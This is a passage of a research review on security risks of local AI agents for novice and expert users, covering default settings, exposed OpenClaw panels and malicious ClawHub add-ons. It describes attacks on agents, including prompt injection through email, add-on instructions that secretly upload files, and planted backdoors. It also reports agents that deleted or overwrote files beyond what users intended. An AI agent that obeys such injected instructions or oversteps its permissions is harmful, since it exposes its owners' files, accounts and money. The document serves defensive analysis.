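The wider research is also divided. *SoK (or SoLK?)* (Wei, Mink and colleagues, 2024) reviewed in detail 47 papers that compared the security behavior of different groups of people. Technical expertise made a difference in 7 of the 12 papers that examined it, with more expert people usually taking more precautions. Education made a difference in 4 of 14. Some researchers found that people with better internet skills fell for fewer phishing messages, and others found no connection. Only three papers considered income, and in one of them people with lower incomes took more precautions.

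Counting papers this way has limits because a small study can easily miss a real difference. Wei and colleagues also reviewed behaviour, such as choosing passwords and installing updates, rather than losses, and people who take more precautions than average can still lose more money.

The findings conflict much less when exposure, detection, severity and recall are considered separately. The Montreal trial mostly measured exposure, or how often people encounter something dangerous, while the Waterloo experiment measured detection, or how well they recognise it. Experts can encounter more threats and also be better at recognising them, so their overall risk depends on which difference is larger.

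In the Waterloo figures, novices misjudged 32% of the programs and experts 19%, so a novice made about 1.7 times as many mistakes per program. At those rates, an expert who considers more than 1.7 times as many programs as a novice will make more mistakes in total. Use can easily differ by that much. In Montreal, the number of files people downloaded in four months ranged from 19 to 3,341.

Nearly all of this research fails to measure severity. In the trial, a blocked virus counted the same as an infection, and in the surveys a $20 loss counted the same as a $20,000 loss. Heung and colleagues cite a US Department of Justice report that put the average loss from identity theft at $880. That is 4.4% of a year's income for someone who earns $20,000 and 0.9% for someone who earns $100,000, so two groups with the same rate of theft could suffer very different amounts of hardship.

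Recall affects the surveys most, because people can report only what they noticed and remember. In Montreal, the researchers collected 15 reports from participants whose laptops had a threat that the antivirus missed. In seven of these, the participant had noticed nothing strange and would probably have answered "no" to a survey question about malware.

If less educated people notice or remember fewer of their incidents, that alone could produce the overall gap that Redmiles and colleagues found. For example, if 60% of each group had an incident, and 88% of the affected graduates but 78% of the other affected people reported one, the results would almost exactly match the observed 53% and 47%. The gap for stolen information is harder to explain this way, because if the true rates were equal, people without a degree would have to report such thefts less than two thirds as often as graduates.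 It seems more likely that some of that gap is real, perhaps because graduates have more accounts and cards.

Expertise probably improves judgement, but it often comes with heavier use, which likely cancels some or all of the benefit. Money probably matters more after an attack than before it. Neither claim is well established, because no study here followed the same people from exposure to final loss.

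### What carries over to local agents

None of these researchers studied local agents, so everything in this part is inference. The link between use and exposure should carry over to agents most easily, since every delegated task is another chance for failure.

Novices probably judge agents by appearance too, and this may be more dangerous than it is with malware. Badly made malware may have a typo in its window, but an agent writes fluent, confident messages whether it has sorted a folder or deleted everything in it. The useful clues are in the files and commands, which the novices at Waterloo handled badly.

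Two kinds of protection against malware and fraud probably don't carry over to agent failures. The first is having little to steal. Someone with little money and few accounts may be a poor target for a thief, but an agent that misunderstands a request is as likely to delete that person's photographs as anyone else's. The second is antivirus software, which caught 95 of the 115 threats in Montreal regardless of how much the owner knew. Antivirus software looks for malicious code, but an agent that deletes the wrong folder typically uses an ordinary command that the owner has authorised it to run, so there may be nothing malicious to find.

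The biggest change may be in novices' exposure to risk. A person who has never opened a command line is unlikely to erase a drive by mistyping a command. This lack of knowledge protects novices and may partly explain why they sometimes fare no worse than experts. A local agent removes much of that protection, because a novice can ask in ordinary language for work that used to require an expert, and the agent runs the commands.

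The Waterloo error rates can illustrate how much this could matter, although judging downloads is a different task from supervising an agent. Suppose an expert makes 50 risky decisions a year and a novice makes 10, and then an agent brings the novice up to 50 as well:

| | Risky decisions a year | Share wrong | Mistakes a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 50 | 19% | 9.5 |
| Novice before the agent | 10 | 32% | 3.2 |
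| Novice with the agent | 50 | 32% | 16 |

The novice goes from making a third as many mistakes as the expert to making nearly twice as many, although neither person's judgement has changed. If this is roughly right, the older findings that novices fare no worse than experts would be a poor guide to what happens when novices use agents heavily.

Agents may not cause novices to have more failures than experts. Novices could already paste commands from a web forum without understanding them, and a good agent may choose safer commands. An agent might also recognise a malicious installer that its owner would have trusted. Experts will probably increase their use too. If agents raise use fivefold for both groups, experts would still have more failures, as they may have had with malware, although novices without backups could lose more.

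All of this depends on how many novices run local agents and what they ask them to do. We can't determine either from OpenClaw's GitHub stars or ChatGPT Work's inclusion in the free plan. The exposure gap will probably close sooner for an agent built into a popular app than for one that owners must install and connect themselves.

A trial like the one in Montreal could measure the rest. Researchers would record tasks, failures and recoveries on people's own machines, so the results would not depend on anyone noticing a loss. The trial would need many more than 50 people. If 10% of novices and 5% of experts suffered a loss, researchers would need about 430 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

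## Default settings and who lives with them

A default setting applies until the user changes it, so it matters most to people who never do. They may not know the setting exists, or may be afraid of breaking something. As novices start to use the same agents as experts, the defaults will help determine whether they also face the same risks.

Suppose an agent has one safety setting. A user has a 2% chance of a serious failure in a year with the setting on and a 10% chance with it off. Suppose also that experts are six times as likely as novices to change whatever setting they start with. All the figures are hypothetical:

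| Default | Experts who change it | Novices who change it | Experts' risk | Novices' risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off | 60% | 10% | 5.2% | 9.2% |
| On | 30% | 5% | 4.4% | 2.4% |

Turning the protection on by default cuts the novices' risk by about three quarters and the experts' by about 15%. The experts, who had the lower risk before the change, now have the higher risk because more of them turn the protection off.

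The example assumes that experts change settings more often, which is plausible, but there is little evidence of this for agents. Zheng and colleagues asked ten non-technical people, and no experts, to rate eight aspects of their own knowledge and attitudes about agent security. Confidence in configuring an agent received the lowest rating, 2.4 out of 5.

### What agents allow at the start

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* compares the starting settings of six coding harnesses. An agent can reach a file either through the harness's own file tools or by running a command in the operating system. In this table, the two middle columns apply to the file tools and the last one to commands:

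| Harness | Changing files in the project folder | Reaching files outside it | Sandbox for commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Asks | Asks | Off until the user turns it on |
| Codex | Allowed | Asks to read, refuses to write | On |
| OpenCode | Allowed | Asks | None |
| Gemini CLI | Asks | Refuses | Off until the user turns it on |
| Cursor | Allowed | Allowed | On |
| VS Code Copilot | Asks | Refuses | Off until the user turns it on |

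No harness is strict in every respect. Gemini CLI and Copilot look the most cautious, but with the sandbox off, a command may reach a file that the file tool would refuse to open. The study found this loophole in 77 of its 290 reports. Codex edits the project freely, but its sandbox limits what commands can do outside it. If a command fails inside the sandbox, both Codex and Cursor offer to rerun it without the sandbox.

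OpenAI's guide to Codex matches the Codex row. Any of these settings can change with a new release, so the table indicates how much the products differ but is not a lasting ranking.

Default settings also vary among consumer desktop agents. The local version of ChatGPT Work is essentially Codex, so it probably has similar default limits. Claude Cowork must ask before it permanently deletes a file, but that rule does not mention overwriting, which was slightly more common than deletion in the 290 reports.

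OpenClaw starts with fewer limits than any of these, with no approval prompts and, according to its own documentation, no sandbox. Zheng and colleagues, however, write that since releases 2026.3.31 and 2026.4.1, commands run in a sandbox by default if the computer has the software a sandbox needs. Yet their own check of a Linux machine listed the sandbox setting as absent or off. Even if they are right about the newer releases, novices are less likely to have that software and so less likely to be protected. Version 2.0 added a sandbox for untrusted code, but it is also off by default, according to The Register's *OpenClaw 2.0 pours glitter on slow-burning security dumpster fire* (2026).

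### Counting exposed control panels

OpenClaw's owner can instruct the agent and change its settings through a web control panel. A stranger who reaches the panel and gets past any login can use whatever the agent can use. In early 2026 several security companies scanned the internet for these panels.

Censys searched for the page's title (*OpenClaw in the Wild*). Bitsight ran daily scans of the network port that OpenClaw normally uses (Cruz, *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*). SecurityScorecard matched the small icon that browsers show beside a page's title, along with other clues (*SecurityScorecard STRIKE Report Analysis*, 2026). The news story *More than 135,000 OpenClaw instances exposed to internet in latest vibe-coded disaster* reports SecurityScorecard's later figure, and *ASTELD* (2026), a scheme for classifying agents, cites an estimate for March.

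| Exposed instances | Date in 2026 | Source | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21,639 | 31 January | Censys | Page titles |
| Over 30,000 | 27 January to 8 February | Cruz | Daily port scans, added up |
| 40,214 | Published 9 February | *SecurityScorecard STRIKE Report Analysis* | Icons, certificates and domain names |
| Over 135,000 | February | *More than 135,000 OpenClaw instances exposed to internet in latest vibe-coded disaster* | Later SecurityScorecard count |
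| About 500,000 or more | Late March | *ASTELD* | "Live checks", second-hand |

The rise from the first row to the last partly reflects real growth. In SecurityScorecard's *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface*, the company's head of threat research says that exposure usually falls after a first scan, as people fix their machines, but this time it kept rising because new users kept arriving. The methods also differ, so the rows are not directly comparable. Bitsight's total, for example, includes instances their owners had since switched off.

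These figures do not show how many people were harmed. Censys found that most of the panels it could see required a password-like token to use. Many instances were also on rented servers rather than people's own computers. Of those SecurityScorecard found, 45% were on Alibaba Cloud and 24.5% on DigitalOcean. An intruder on a rented server is less likely to find family photographs, but could still use any email or chat account the owner had connected.

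### Who opened the panels?

SecurityScorecard blamed the product, saying that OpenClaw accepted connections from any network "out of the box". *SecurityScorecard STRIKE Report Analysis* checked the claim against OpenClaw's code and found that the default depended on how the owner had installed the program. An ordinary installation accepted connections only from the same computer, while a Docker installation, which packages the program with everything it needs to run, accepted them from the network. OpenClaw confirms both defaults in its documentation and tells Docker users to require a login.

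The age of the software matters as well. About 78% of the instances SecurityScorecard found still carried one of the project's earlier names, Clawdbot or Moltbot. Cruz points out that before the first release under the name OpenClaw, an owner could run the panel without a login. OpenClaw now requires a login and creates a token during set-up.

On an ordinary installation, the owner usually had to open the panel to the network. Cruz describes how owners did this. They wanted to reach the panel from anywhere, so they set it to accept network connections. The browser then showed an error message that named the setting for relaxing the security check. When they turned that setting on, OpenClaw asked for a password or token, but it accepted the single letter "a".

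A more capable owner may instead put a reverse proxy, a program that passes on visitors' requests, in front of the panel. This can leave a larger security hole than the simpler workaround, because OpenClaw receives the requests as if they came from the owner's own computer and may let anyone use the panel without logging in.

These owners did change a safe default, but it kept them from doing something they wanted to do, and the error message showed them an unsafe way to do it. A button that set up a private connection between the owner's phone and computer would probably have prevented more exposure than another warning. OpenClaw already shows a warning during installation, and Cruz thinks most people click past it.

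*Then there is prompt injection, a malicious email,* (2026) classifies the weaknesses described in security reports about OpenClaw. Access problems made up 35.3% of them, about twice the share for injection attacks (16.7%). The access category includes permissive defaults, but also exposed panels, weak logins and agents that exceeded their permissions, so the study does not show how much defaults alone contributed.

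Keeping the panel private doesn't remove every risk. Techzine notes that the one-click attack on releases before 2026.1.29 worked even if the panel accepted only local connections. In March 2026 China's national computer emergency response team, CNCERT/CC, warned that OpenClaw posed serious security risks. Zheng and colleagues cite this warning among several and conclude that OpenClaw grants far-reaching privileges without matching protection.

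### The model is a setting too

Because the harness sets few limits, the owner's protection depends largely on which model they connect. *Don't Let the Claw Grip Your Hand* (Shan, Xin and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenClaw on 47 hostile tasks with each of six models. Claude Opus 4.6 blocked 83% of them, Qwen3 Max 68%, GPT 5.3 Codex 49%, Kimi K2.5 28%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 23% and DeepSeek V3.2 17%. The average was about 45%.

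Zheng and colleagues mistakenly give 17% as the average over all 47 tasks. In the original study, by Shan and colleagues, it is the average for just three tasks, in which the agent had to reach a file outside its permitted folder. With six models, that makes 18 combinations, so the figure represents about three successful defences. Shan and colleagues also logged these attempts instead of blocking them, so they measured whether the model would refuse, not whether a working sandbox would stop them. One of the three tasks was to read a system log, which an owner might have good reason to request.

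The differences between models matter more than the average. DeepSeek's models have generally been cheaper than Anthropic's, so an owner saving money could easily have ended up with much less protection. Shan and colleagues also tested an extra layer that blocked risky commands or held them for human approval. It raised GPT 5.3 Codex's rate from 49% to 66%, but DeepSeek's only from 17% to 19%. Newer models may well rank differently.

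### Paying someone else to choose

People who can't install OpenClaw can pay someone to do it. In China this became a business in spring 2026, during a boom that MIT Technology Review covered in March ("Hustlers are cashing in on China's OpenClaw AI craze", cited by Zheng and colleagues).

When someone pays to have an agent installed, the installer chooses the settings but the customer bears the consequences. The customer wants the agent to work that day and will complain if a sandbox blocks a job, whereas an exposed panel may cause no trouble until long after the installer has gone. The installer also clicks through the warnings, so the customer may never see them. The customer may not know whether the installer kept a copy of the access token.

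A good installer could still leave a novice safer than they would have been on their own, by setting up a restricted account, a backup and a spending limit. It is unclear whether installers more often left people safer or less safe. *SecurityScorecard STRIKE Report Analysis* reports that 37% of the exposed instances were in China, but a scan doesn't show who set them up. Safer defaults would also help people who hire installers, because a hurried installer would have to do extra work to remove the protection.

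### Three barriers and a protective add-on

Zheng and colleagues describe three barriers between a non-technical owner and a safe installation. The owner may not understand the risk, because security reports are full of jargon. An owner who understands the risk may not know the fix, and one who knows the fix may not be able to carry it out. An owner has to get past all three barriers, so if half of the remaining owners get past each one, only an eighth end up with a safe installation.

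The researchers propose Aegis4All, an add-on that the owner controls by typing three short commands to the agent. The first checks OpenClaw's settings and scores them out of 100. The second adds safety rules to the text the agent reads at the start of each session, and the third shows repair instructions.

Ten people with no programming or system administration experience tried it. All of them ran the check and made at least one repair, and six completed the repairs. The average score rose from 67.75 to 83.30. Six of the seven people who understood the instructions completed the repairs, while none of the three who found them confusing did. (People who got stuck may also have been more likely to call the instructions confusing.)

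The result is encouraging about what novices can do with help, but it is weak evidence about losses. Aegis4All calculated the score itself, so a higher score mainly shows that people followed its advice. The study also had no comparison group using, for example, OpenClaw's own security check.

Aegis4All also could not make some important repairs. On the Windows test machine, the agent ran with administrator rights, which let it change almost anything on the computer. Aegis4All did not move it to a more limited account because that would have shut the agent down. The safety rules Aegis4All adds are only written instructions to the model, and in 56 of the 290 file reports the model had failed to follow an instruction.

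An add-on helps least with the first barrier, because owners have to suspect a problem before they look for a solution. They then have to pick a trustworthy add-on from a marketplace that also contains malicious ones. OpenClaw's developers could remove all three barriers for many of these settings by making the safer values the defaults, whether or not a law requires it. Other protections, such as a spending limit with the company that supplies the model, would still require the owner to act.

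### Safer defaults in older software

Windows XP came with a firewall that rejected connections the computer had not requested, but Microsoft generally left it off by default. In August 2003 the Blaster worm spread between Windows computers without anyone opening a file or clicking a link. A year later Microsoft released Service Pack 2, a free update that switched the firewall on. The firewall could keep Blaster out of an unpatched computer even if the owner had never heard of firewalls. Its effect on overall infections is harder to determine because Service Pack 2 also changed many other parts of Windows.

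A better default in a new release doesn't help people who stay on the old one. Automatic updates address this, and OpenClaw is an example of why they matter. Most of the exposed instances in SecurityScorecard's February report were running releases from under the project's earlier names, although it had taken its final name only ten days before. Bitsight saw the number of Moltbot instances rise after the project had become OpenClaw.

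Automatic updates can also introduce new security issues. Zheng and colleagues describe an audit in which each OpenClaw release over three months introduced three to five of them on average. They advise owners to install security fixes at once and wait three to five days before installing anything else. This is sensible, but owners have to read the release notes to tell which updates are security fixes. The developers could spare them this work by releasing security fixes separately and installing only those automatically.

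Android offers a third model. Since 2020 it has withdrawn sensitive permissions, such as access to the microphone or location, from apps that have gone unused for a few months. If the owner reopens one of these apps, the app has to request the permissions again. This causes little inconvenience because the owner wasn't using the app.

The idea would need adapting for agents. OpenClaw runs all the time, so it would never count as unused, but an email account its owner connected for one job in March may still be connected in December. A harness could track each account and folder separately and withdraw access to those the agent no longer needs.

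These examples make it plausible that defaults protect people who would never have changed a setting, but they aren't enough to estimate how large the effect would be for agents. A scan of OpenClaw panels that recorded each one's version and whether it required a login would show how much difference the new login rule had made.

### Will people put up with strict defaults?

An agent without access to anything isn't much use. The researcher Colin Shea-Blymyer told Fortune (2026) that the more access people give these systems, "the more fun and interesting they're going to be", and the more dangerous.

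Strict settings can also lead users to turn off protections. In 41 of the 290 file reports, a sandbox was poorly suited to the work. Repeated offers to rerun failed commands outside the sandbox led some people to disable it entirely. One Cursor user turned off delete protection so that the agent could clear up duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

Whether this defeats the purpose of the strict default depends on how many users turn it off and how much risk they then face. In the hypothetical example at the start, users who turned it off faced only the 10% risk of the looser default, so the strict default could not do worse on average. Suppose instead that frustrated users switch to a full-access mode with a 20% risk, while everyone else stays at 2%. The average risk then passes 10% once about 44% of users have switched. Even novices might switch, because turning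 off every protection may take only one command copied from a forum.

A harness can make that less likely by offering smaller exceptions, such as one extra folder or one task without the usual limits, after which the default returns. It can also set looser limits on changes that the user can reverse than on other changes. YoloFS, a file system from the same researchers as the file study, works this way. It holds back an agent's changes until the user accepts them, and prompts the user during the work only about sensitive files. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded 99% of the time both with and without YoloFS, but needed less input from the user with it. However, YoloFS is built for Linux, which few novices use.

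## Add-ons: what browser extensions show about agent marketplaces

Default settings limit the agent as its developers release it, but owners can then install add-ons written by strangers. These add-ons usually get all the access the agent has. Browser extensions have posed the same problem for more than a decade, so researchers have had time to see which protections help people who can't inspect software themselves.

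### How an add-on gets its power

A browser extension may need very broad access to do a single job. An ad blocker has to read and change every page the user opens, so it could also read a bank statement. Chrome makes developers declare the permissions an extension needs, but some agent add-ons declare none. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (Yang, Ying and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an add-on for summarising spreadsheets whose last instruction is to upload the file to an outside address for "validation". The theft needs no code, and the user could still get a good summary.

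An add-on can also change after the user has installed it. Its developer can update it, sell it, or have the account password stolen. Sometimes a small update is enough to make an add-on harmful. Hsu, Tran and Fass (2024), in *What is in the Chrome Web Store?*, found a harmless extension with the same code as a malicious cryptocurrency wallet. The harmful part could not run because the extension lacked two permissions, which an update could request.

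### How well Google's reviews work

Jagpal, Dingle and colleagues (2015), in *Trends and Lessons from Three Years Fighting Malicious Extensions*, describe WebEval, Google's system for finding malware in Chrome's extension store. Over three years they detected 9,523 malicious extensions, nearly 10% of all those submitted. They report a detection rate of 96.5%, and they removed half of the malware within 25 minutes of its creation. Fewer than 100 malicious extensions escaped immediate detection.

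Using records from July 2020 to May 2023, Hsu and colleagues found that extensions containing malware stayed listed for an average of 380 days between their last update and their removal, and that one lasted eight and a half years.

The two results are compatible. Hsu and colleagues used a service that copied the store's listings once a day, so it would have missed most extensions that Google removed within minutes. They mainly measured malware that got past the first check, and a few very old extensions pulled up the average. Google's reviews apparently stop a lot of malware quickly, but whatever they miss can stay up for a year or more.

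Hsu and colleagues counted 346 million installations of risky extensions over about three years. Malware accounted for 280 million, breaches of store policy for 63 million and known security holes for 3 million. A person with three such extensions counts three times, and the researchers did not measure how many people lost anything.

Google routinely removes extensions from its store. *Did I Vet You Before?* (2024) tracked 366,617 extensions and found that 52% were gone by March 2024. Google had taken down 79% of those for infringements, or about 41% of all the extensions tracked. It could probably have acted faster in some cases. In early 2023 it removed three screenshot extensions over eight weeks, although all three had the same background code, as did six others that stayed up.

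### When a trusted update turns hostile

Cyberhaven sells software that stops employees from leaking company data, so its customers are businesses that already take security seriously. On 24 December 2024 an attacker phished an employee's login for the Chrome store, then used it to publish a malicious version of Cyberhaven's extension. Ting (2024), the company's chief executive, wrote in *Cyberhaven's Chrome extension security incident and what we're doing about it* that this version was active for about 25 hours and could steal the cookies that keep people signed in to certain websites. It affected only browsers that updated automatically during that time, he wrote.

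Checking the extension before installing it would not have helped these users, because the version they first installed was safe. Automatic updates also delivered the repaired version, but they make every user depend on how well the developer protects a password.

RH-ISAC's *Cyberhaven Extension Compromise Part of Broader Campaign Affecting Multiple Chrome Extensions* reports that the wider attack affected at least 16 extensions, with over a million estimated infections. GASA's *Cyberhaven and the Chrome Extension Breach* gives a later count of 35 extensions, and about 400,000 users for Cyberhaven's alone. The attackers emailed developers a false warning that their extension broke the store's rules, with a link to a fake Google login page. Some developers typed in their passwords, even though they probably know more about software than most of their users.

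Two cases from the summer of 2026 show other ways that users can lose control of an extension they trust. ModHeader, a tool for testing websites, had more than 1.6 million downloads when researchers found hidden code that could record the sites a user visits and send the list to a Chinese-owned server. SC Media's *Malicious ModHeader extension pulled from Chrome and Edge stores* (2026) adds that the collection was off by default, so it is unclear how much data users lost.

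In August 2026, Zanki reported in *19 Chrome and Edge Extensions Deliver a Wallet Drainer and Credential-Stealing Payloads* that 19 extensions were delivering malware, including code that empties cryptocurrency wallets. According to CyberInsider, the attackers had created 14 and acquired the other five from legitimate developers. One of the five, which restores right-clicking on websites that block it, had about 70,000 users on Chrome and 10,000 on Edge. These figures show only how many people had the extension, although the headline of TechSpot's *Popular Chrome extensions were quietly weaponized to steal crypto from 80,000 users* (2026) appears to treat all of them as victims of theft.

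Hostile updates reduce the value of expertise. Suppose that 1% of add-ons are malicious when listed and another 1% turn malicious through updates within a year. An expert spots 80% of the first group and a novice 20%, but neither can anticipate the second. The expert's risk per add-on is then 0.2% + 1% = 1.2%, and the novice's is 0.8% + 1% = 1.8%. The novice faces one and a half times the expert's risk, compared with four times if there were no hostile updates. An expert who installs twice as many add-ons therefore faces more risk overall than the novice.

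### Counting malicious add-ons on ClawHub

In February 2026 researchers found hundreds of malicious add-ons on ClawHub, OpenClaw's public marketplace, spread by a campaign they named ClawHavoc. The add-ons posed as useful tools, and their installation instructions tricked people into running the attackers' commands. Some installed programs that steal passwords, and others gave the attackers remote control of the computer.

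Published counts of malicious add-ons range from 95 to 824. Most of them appear in Koc, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *ClawHub Security Signals*, an analysis of 67,453 add-ons, or in Yang and colleagues:

| Date in 2026 | Add-ons examined | Count | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 2,857 on ClawHub | 341 (11.9%) | Malicious, according to the security company Koi |
| Later | ClawHub after it had grown | 824 | Koi's updated figure |
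| By June | 98,380 from public sources | 157 (0.16%) | Confirmed malicious by Liu and colleagues |
| By November | The same 157 | 95 | Still malicious after Yang and colleagues checked them |
| 31 May | 67,453 on ClawHub | 206 (0.3%) | Malicious, according to ClawHub's automated review |
| 31 May | The same 67,453 | 25,504 (37.8%) | "Suspicious", according to the same review |

The share of malicious add-ons on ClawHub seems to have fallen from 12% to 0.3% in under four months. Much of that drop reflects the marketplace's growth to about 24 times the size of Koi's sample. Even if all 824 add-ons in Koi's later count had stayed up, they would have made up only 1.2% of the May total. The May snapshot also covers only add-ons that were public on that date, so it probably leaves out many that ClawHub had already removed.

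The definitions also differ. ClawHub labelled one add-on malicious because it openly promotes ways around the tests that websites use to block bots, though bypassing those tests does not necessarily harm the person who installs the add-on. ClawHub's "suspicious" label means that someone should review an add-on before trusting it, and covers unclear descriptions and excessive access as well as possible attacks.

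Koi's 12% is close to the 10% that Jagpal and colleagues found at Google. But Google's figure covers extensions submitted to the store, many of which Google removed within minutes, while Koi's covers add-ons that people could find and install.

### Three scanners that seldom agree

Koc and colleagues compared three scanners that ClawHub runs on its add-ons. VirusTotal passes the files to about 70 antivirus engines. A second scanner searches text and code for risky patterns. The third, NVIDIA's SkillSpector, combines a similar pattern search with a language model to judge what an add-on's instructions and requested access could lead to. At least one scanner flagged 35,600 of the 67,453 add-ons. Of these, 81.9% were flagged by only one scanner, and 468, or 0.69% of the marketplace, were flagged by all three.

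Zheng and colleagues describe the 81.9% as a share of add-ons "flagged as malicious", but most of the flags were SkillSpector's advisory warnings. SkillSpector flagged 49% of the whole marketplace, compared with 8% for VirusTotal and 7% for the pattern scanner. Because SkillSpector flagged so many more add-ons than the other two, at least 71% of the flagged add-ons would have had only one flag however much the scanners agreed. Still, the scanners agreed only slightly more than chance would predict. If they had flagged add-ons at random at the same rates, about 87% of the flagged add-ons would have had only one flag.

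ClawHub judged 206 add-ons malicious. VirusTotal flagged 150 of them, the pattern scanner 26 and SkillSpector 14. Fifty had no flag at all, and ClawHub judged those malicious on other evidence, such as where they came from. A marketplace that relied on SkillSpector alone would have warned people about nearly half of its add-ons and still missed 93% of the ones ClawHub judged malicious.

Koc and colleagues argue that the scanners disagree because they look for different things, not because they are defective. That is at least partly right, since antivirus engines look for malicious files and SkillSpector looks for excessive access. But the final verdicts came from a language model, and the researchers have not published human judgements to check them against. They work for the OpenClaw Foundation and NVIDIA, which makes SkillSpector.

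### Why instructions are harder to scan than code

Yang and colleagues tested scanners on 886 malicious and 591 harmless add-ons:

| Scanner | Malicious add-ons caught | Harmless add-ons blocked |
|---|---|---|
| ClawHub's own rules | 7% | 0% |
| SkillSpector, rules only | 52% | 17% |
| SkillSpector with GPT-5.4 | 94% | 22% |
| Cisco's skill-scanner with Qwen3.6 | 95% | 18% |
| skill-vetter with Qwen3.6 | 93% | 6% |

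The 7% in the first row is for only one of the scanners ClawHub runs, so it isn't the marketplace's overall detection rate. Researchers wrote nearly three quarters of the malicious add-ons, and the scanners generally did worse on real ones. No marketplace in the study uses skill-vetter, the scanner that performed best overall.

Scanners that use only fixed rules often miss malicious instructions because there are so many ways to phrase them. Code that reads a password file has to contain the file's name or build it, but an attacker writing instructions can ask for "whatever the agent uses to sign in". On one set of attacks written in ordinary language, Cisco's scanner caught 7.5% using only its rules, and SkillSpector caught 11.8%. Adding a language model raised those figures to 96.8% and 64.5%.

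A language model can interpret a request but must still determine whether it is legitimate, which depends on what the add-on is for. One scanner blocked a phone-call add-on for sending an access key to the service that issued it, which is how signing in normally works. Another flagged an instruction not to ask permission before "phase 3" of a task, although the instruction only moved the work to its next step. Scanners also often detected attacks but rated them as minor or gave harmless explanations for them.

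These errors matter more when few add-ons are malicious. If 100 out of 10,000 submissions are malicious, skill-vetter would catch 93 and let seven through. It would also block about 624 harmless ones, or 87% of everything it blocked. Having people check all 717 blocked add-ons, at 15 minutes each, would take about 180 hours, compared with 2,500 hours for all 10,000 submissions.

Running skill-vetter on all 67,453 add-ons would cost about $80 with Qwen3.6 and $34,000 with GPT-5.4, based on Yang and colleagues' average cost per scan, so price is not the main obstacle. The GPT-5.4 version caught slightly more of the malicious add-ons but blocked 31% of the harmless ones.

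### When the agent does the installing

OpenClaw can find and install add-ons from ClawHub by itself, so the owner may never see the listing, the author's name or the scanner's warning. Attackers then need a description that gets a model, rather than a person, to install the add-on, and they can test as many versions as they like on the same model. An attacker could also hide an instruction in an email telling the agent to install a particular add-on. If the agent followed it, that one prompt injection would give the attacker lasting access.

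The harm can last after the owner deletes the add-on. Zheng and colleagues summarise an experiment in which Tan and colleagues planted backdoors in the agent's working folder through a series of steps, with a 95.5% success rate. In another, Dong and colleagues used a malicious add-on to trap OpenClaw in repeated checks that used six to seven times the normal amount of model text. An owner who pays the model company by usage would receive a larger bill, although nobody had stolen anything.

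An agent could also judge add-ons better than its owner, because it can read every file each time, which few people will do. The tool skill-vetter, a set of instructions for a coding agent, works this way. Yang and colleagues turned off web access and code execution while the agent inspected the files, a sensible precaution because the agent has to read text that may be written to manipulate it. A novice whose agent ran such a check before every installation might be safer than one who chose add-ons personally, but that would depend largely on the model and on whether the check could stop the installation.

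### Who can judge an add-on?

Star ratings are almost useless for this. Among the Chrome extensions with ratings, Hsu and colleagues found a median score of 5 for harmless ones and 4.997 for malware. About half of the malicious extensions had no ratings at all. Popularity was no better a guide, with an average of 27,000 users for malware and 11,000 for harmless extensions. (Attackers have good reason to acquire popular extensions, and researchers may also be more likely to notice malware in them.)

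*I Spy with My Little Eye* (2016) found that spying extensions had about the same ratings and number of users as other extensions. Users raised problems in written comments about only 12 of the spying extensions (5.5%). Reviewers can describe only what they see, and spying happens in the background, so an expert who relies on reviews is as badly informed as a novice.

Reading an extension's source code helps only the few people who can understand it, and only until the next update. Agent add-ons are easier to read. Only about 10% of those in the data that Koc and colleagues released contained code files, and the main instructions of a typical clean add-on ran to about 4,000 characters, or perhaps 650 words. Someone who can't program could read that in a few minutes and might wonder why a spreadsheet summary has to go to an outside address. Recognising a suspicious address or an unnecessary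 request for a password is harder, and specialists also get these judgements wrong. Yang and colleagues could confirm only 95 of the 157 add-ons that earlier researchers had called malicious.

### What each remedy asks of the user

The main remedies differ in how much they depend on the user's own judgement:

| Remedy | What the user must do | What it misses | Cost to developers |
|---|---|---|---|
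| Review before listing | Nothing | Later updates, unless reviewers check those too | Delays and rejections |
| Scanning | Nothing if it blocks; interpret the result if it only warns | Attacks the scanner misreads | Harmless add-ons blocked |
| Signing | Nothing if the harness checks signatures | Dishonest authors and new owners | Managing keys and proving identity |
| Narrow permissions | Choose, unless the harness sets the limits | Harm within the permitted access | Redesigning add-ons to need less |
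| Remote removal | Nothing if it disables installed copies | Harm already done | Losing users after a mistaken removal |

Warnings leave novices to judge whether a risk matters, which is the hardest part of assessing an add-on. Yang and colleagues found that SkillSpector advised against installing 45.8% of the ClawHub add-ons they examined. An expert can investigate a warning and decide that it doesn't matter, but a novice must either avoid nearly half the add-ons or learn to ignore the advice. Blocking the clearly dangerous add-ons and having people review the doubtful ones would protect both experts and novices without requiring them to interpret warnings.

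Signing lets a harness check that an add-on came from a particular developer and that nobody has altered it. It might have stopped the Cyberhaven attack, because the thief had the store login but not the company's signing keys. It would not have helped with the five extensions that attackers acquired, because a buyer can acquire the keys too. Koc and colleagues describe signing for ClawHub as proposed but not yet in use.

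A browser extension's permissions are only a rough guide to whether it is dangerous. Malicious extensions requested a median of four browser functions and harmless ones requested one, but both groups requested mostly the same functions. Malicious extensions also tended to list many separate Google addresses rather than request access to every site, perhaps because the broader request triggers a closer review. A harness could set much tighter limits for agent add-ons. For example, it could restrict an add-on that renames invoices to one folder and block its network access. Those limits would have stopped the spreadsheet upload even if every scanner had missed it. They help novices most when the harness applies them without asking, because a permission prompt would return the decision to the user.

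Removing an extension from the store does not by itself remove it from computers that already have it. SC Media warned that people who already had ModHeader remained at risk after Google and Microsoft withdrew it. In the August case, Google removed the right-click extension while the Edge version was still serving malware. A marketplace that can disable installed copies could protect people who never read security news, but it could also switch off tools that people depend on.

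All these controls are harder on small developers. A large company can wait out a two-week delay or pay someone to argue with a reviewer, but a hobbyist may give up. Reputation doesn't always help. ClawHub's review labelled a controller for Roku televisions suspicious even though a known OpenClaw maintainer had published it. The label had some basis, because the add-on contained poorly disclosed ways to send it commands through Telegram.

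Strict rules in one marketplace may also push developers and users to another. SkillsMP indexes more than four million add-on files and, according to Yang and colleagues, runs no scanner. A harness could block add-ons from unreviewed sources by default and let owners change the setting. Experts would lose little, but attackers would tell novices to turn the protection off during installation, much as ClawHavoc's instructions persuaded people to run commands they didn't understand.

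## Permission prompts and warnings

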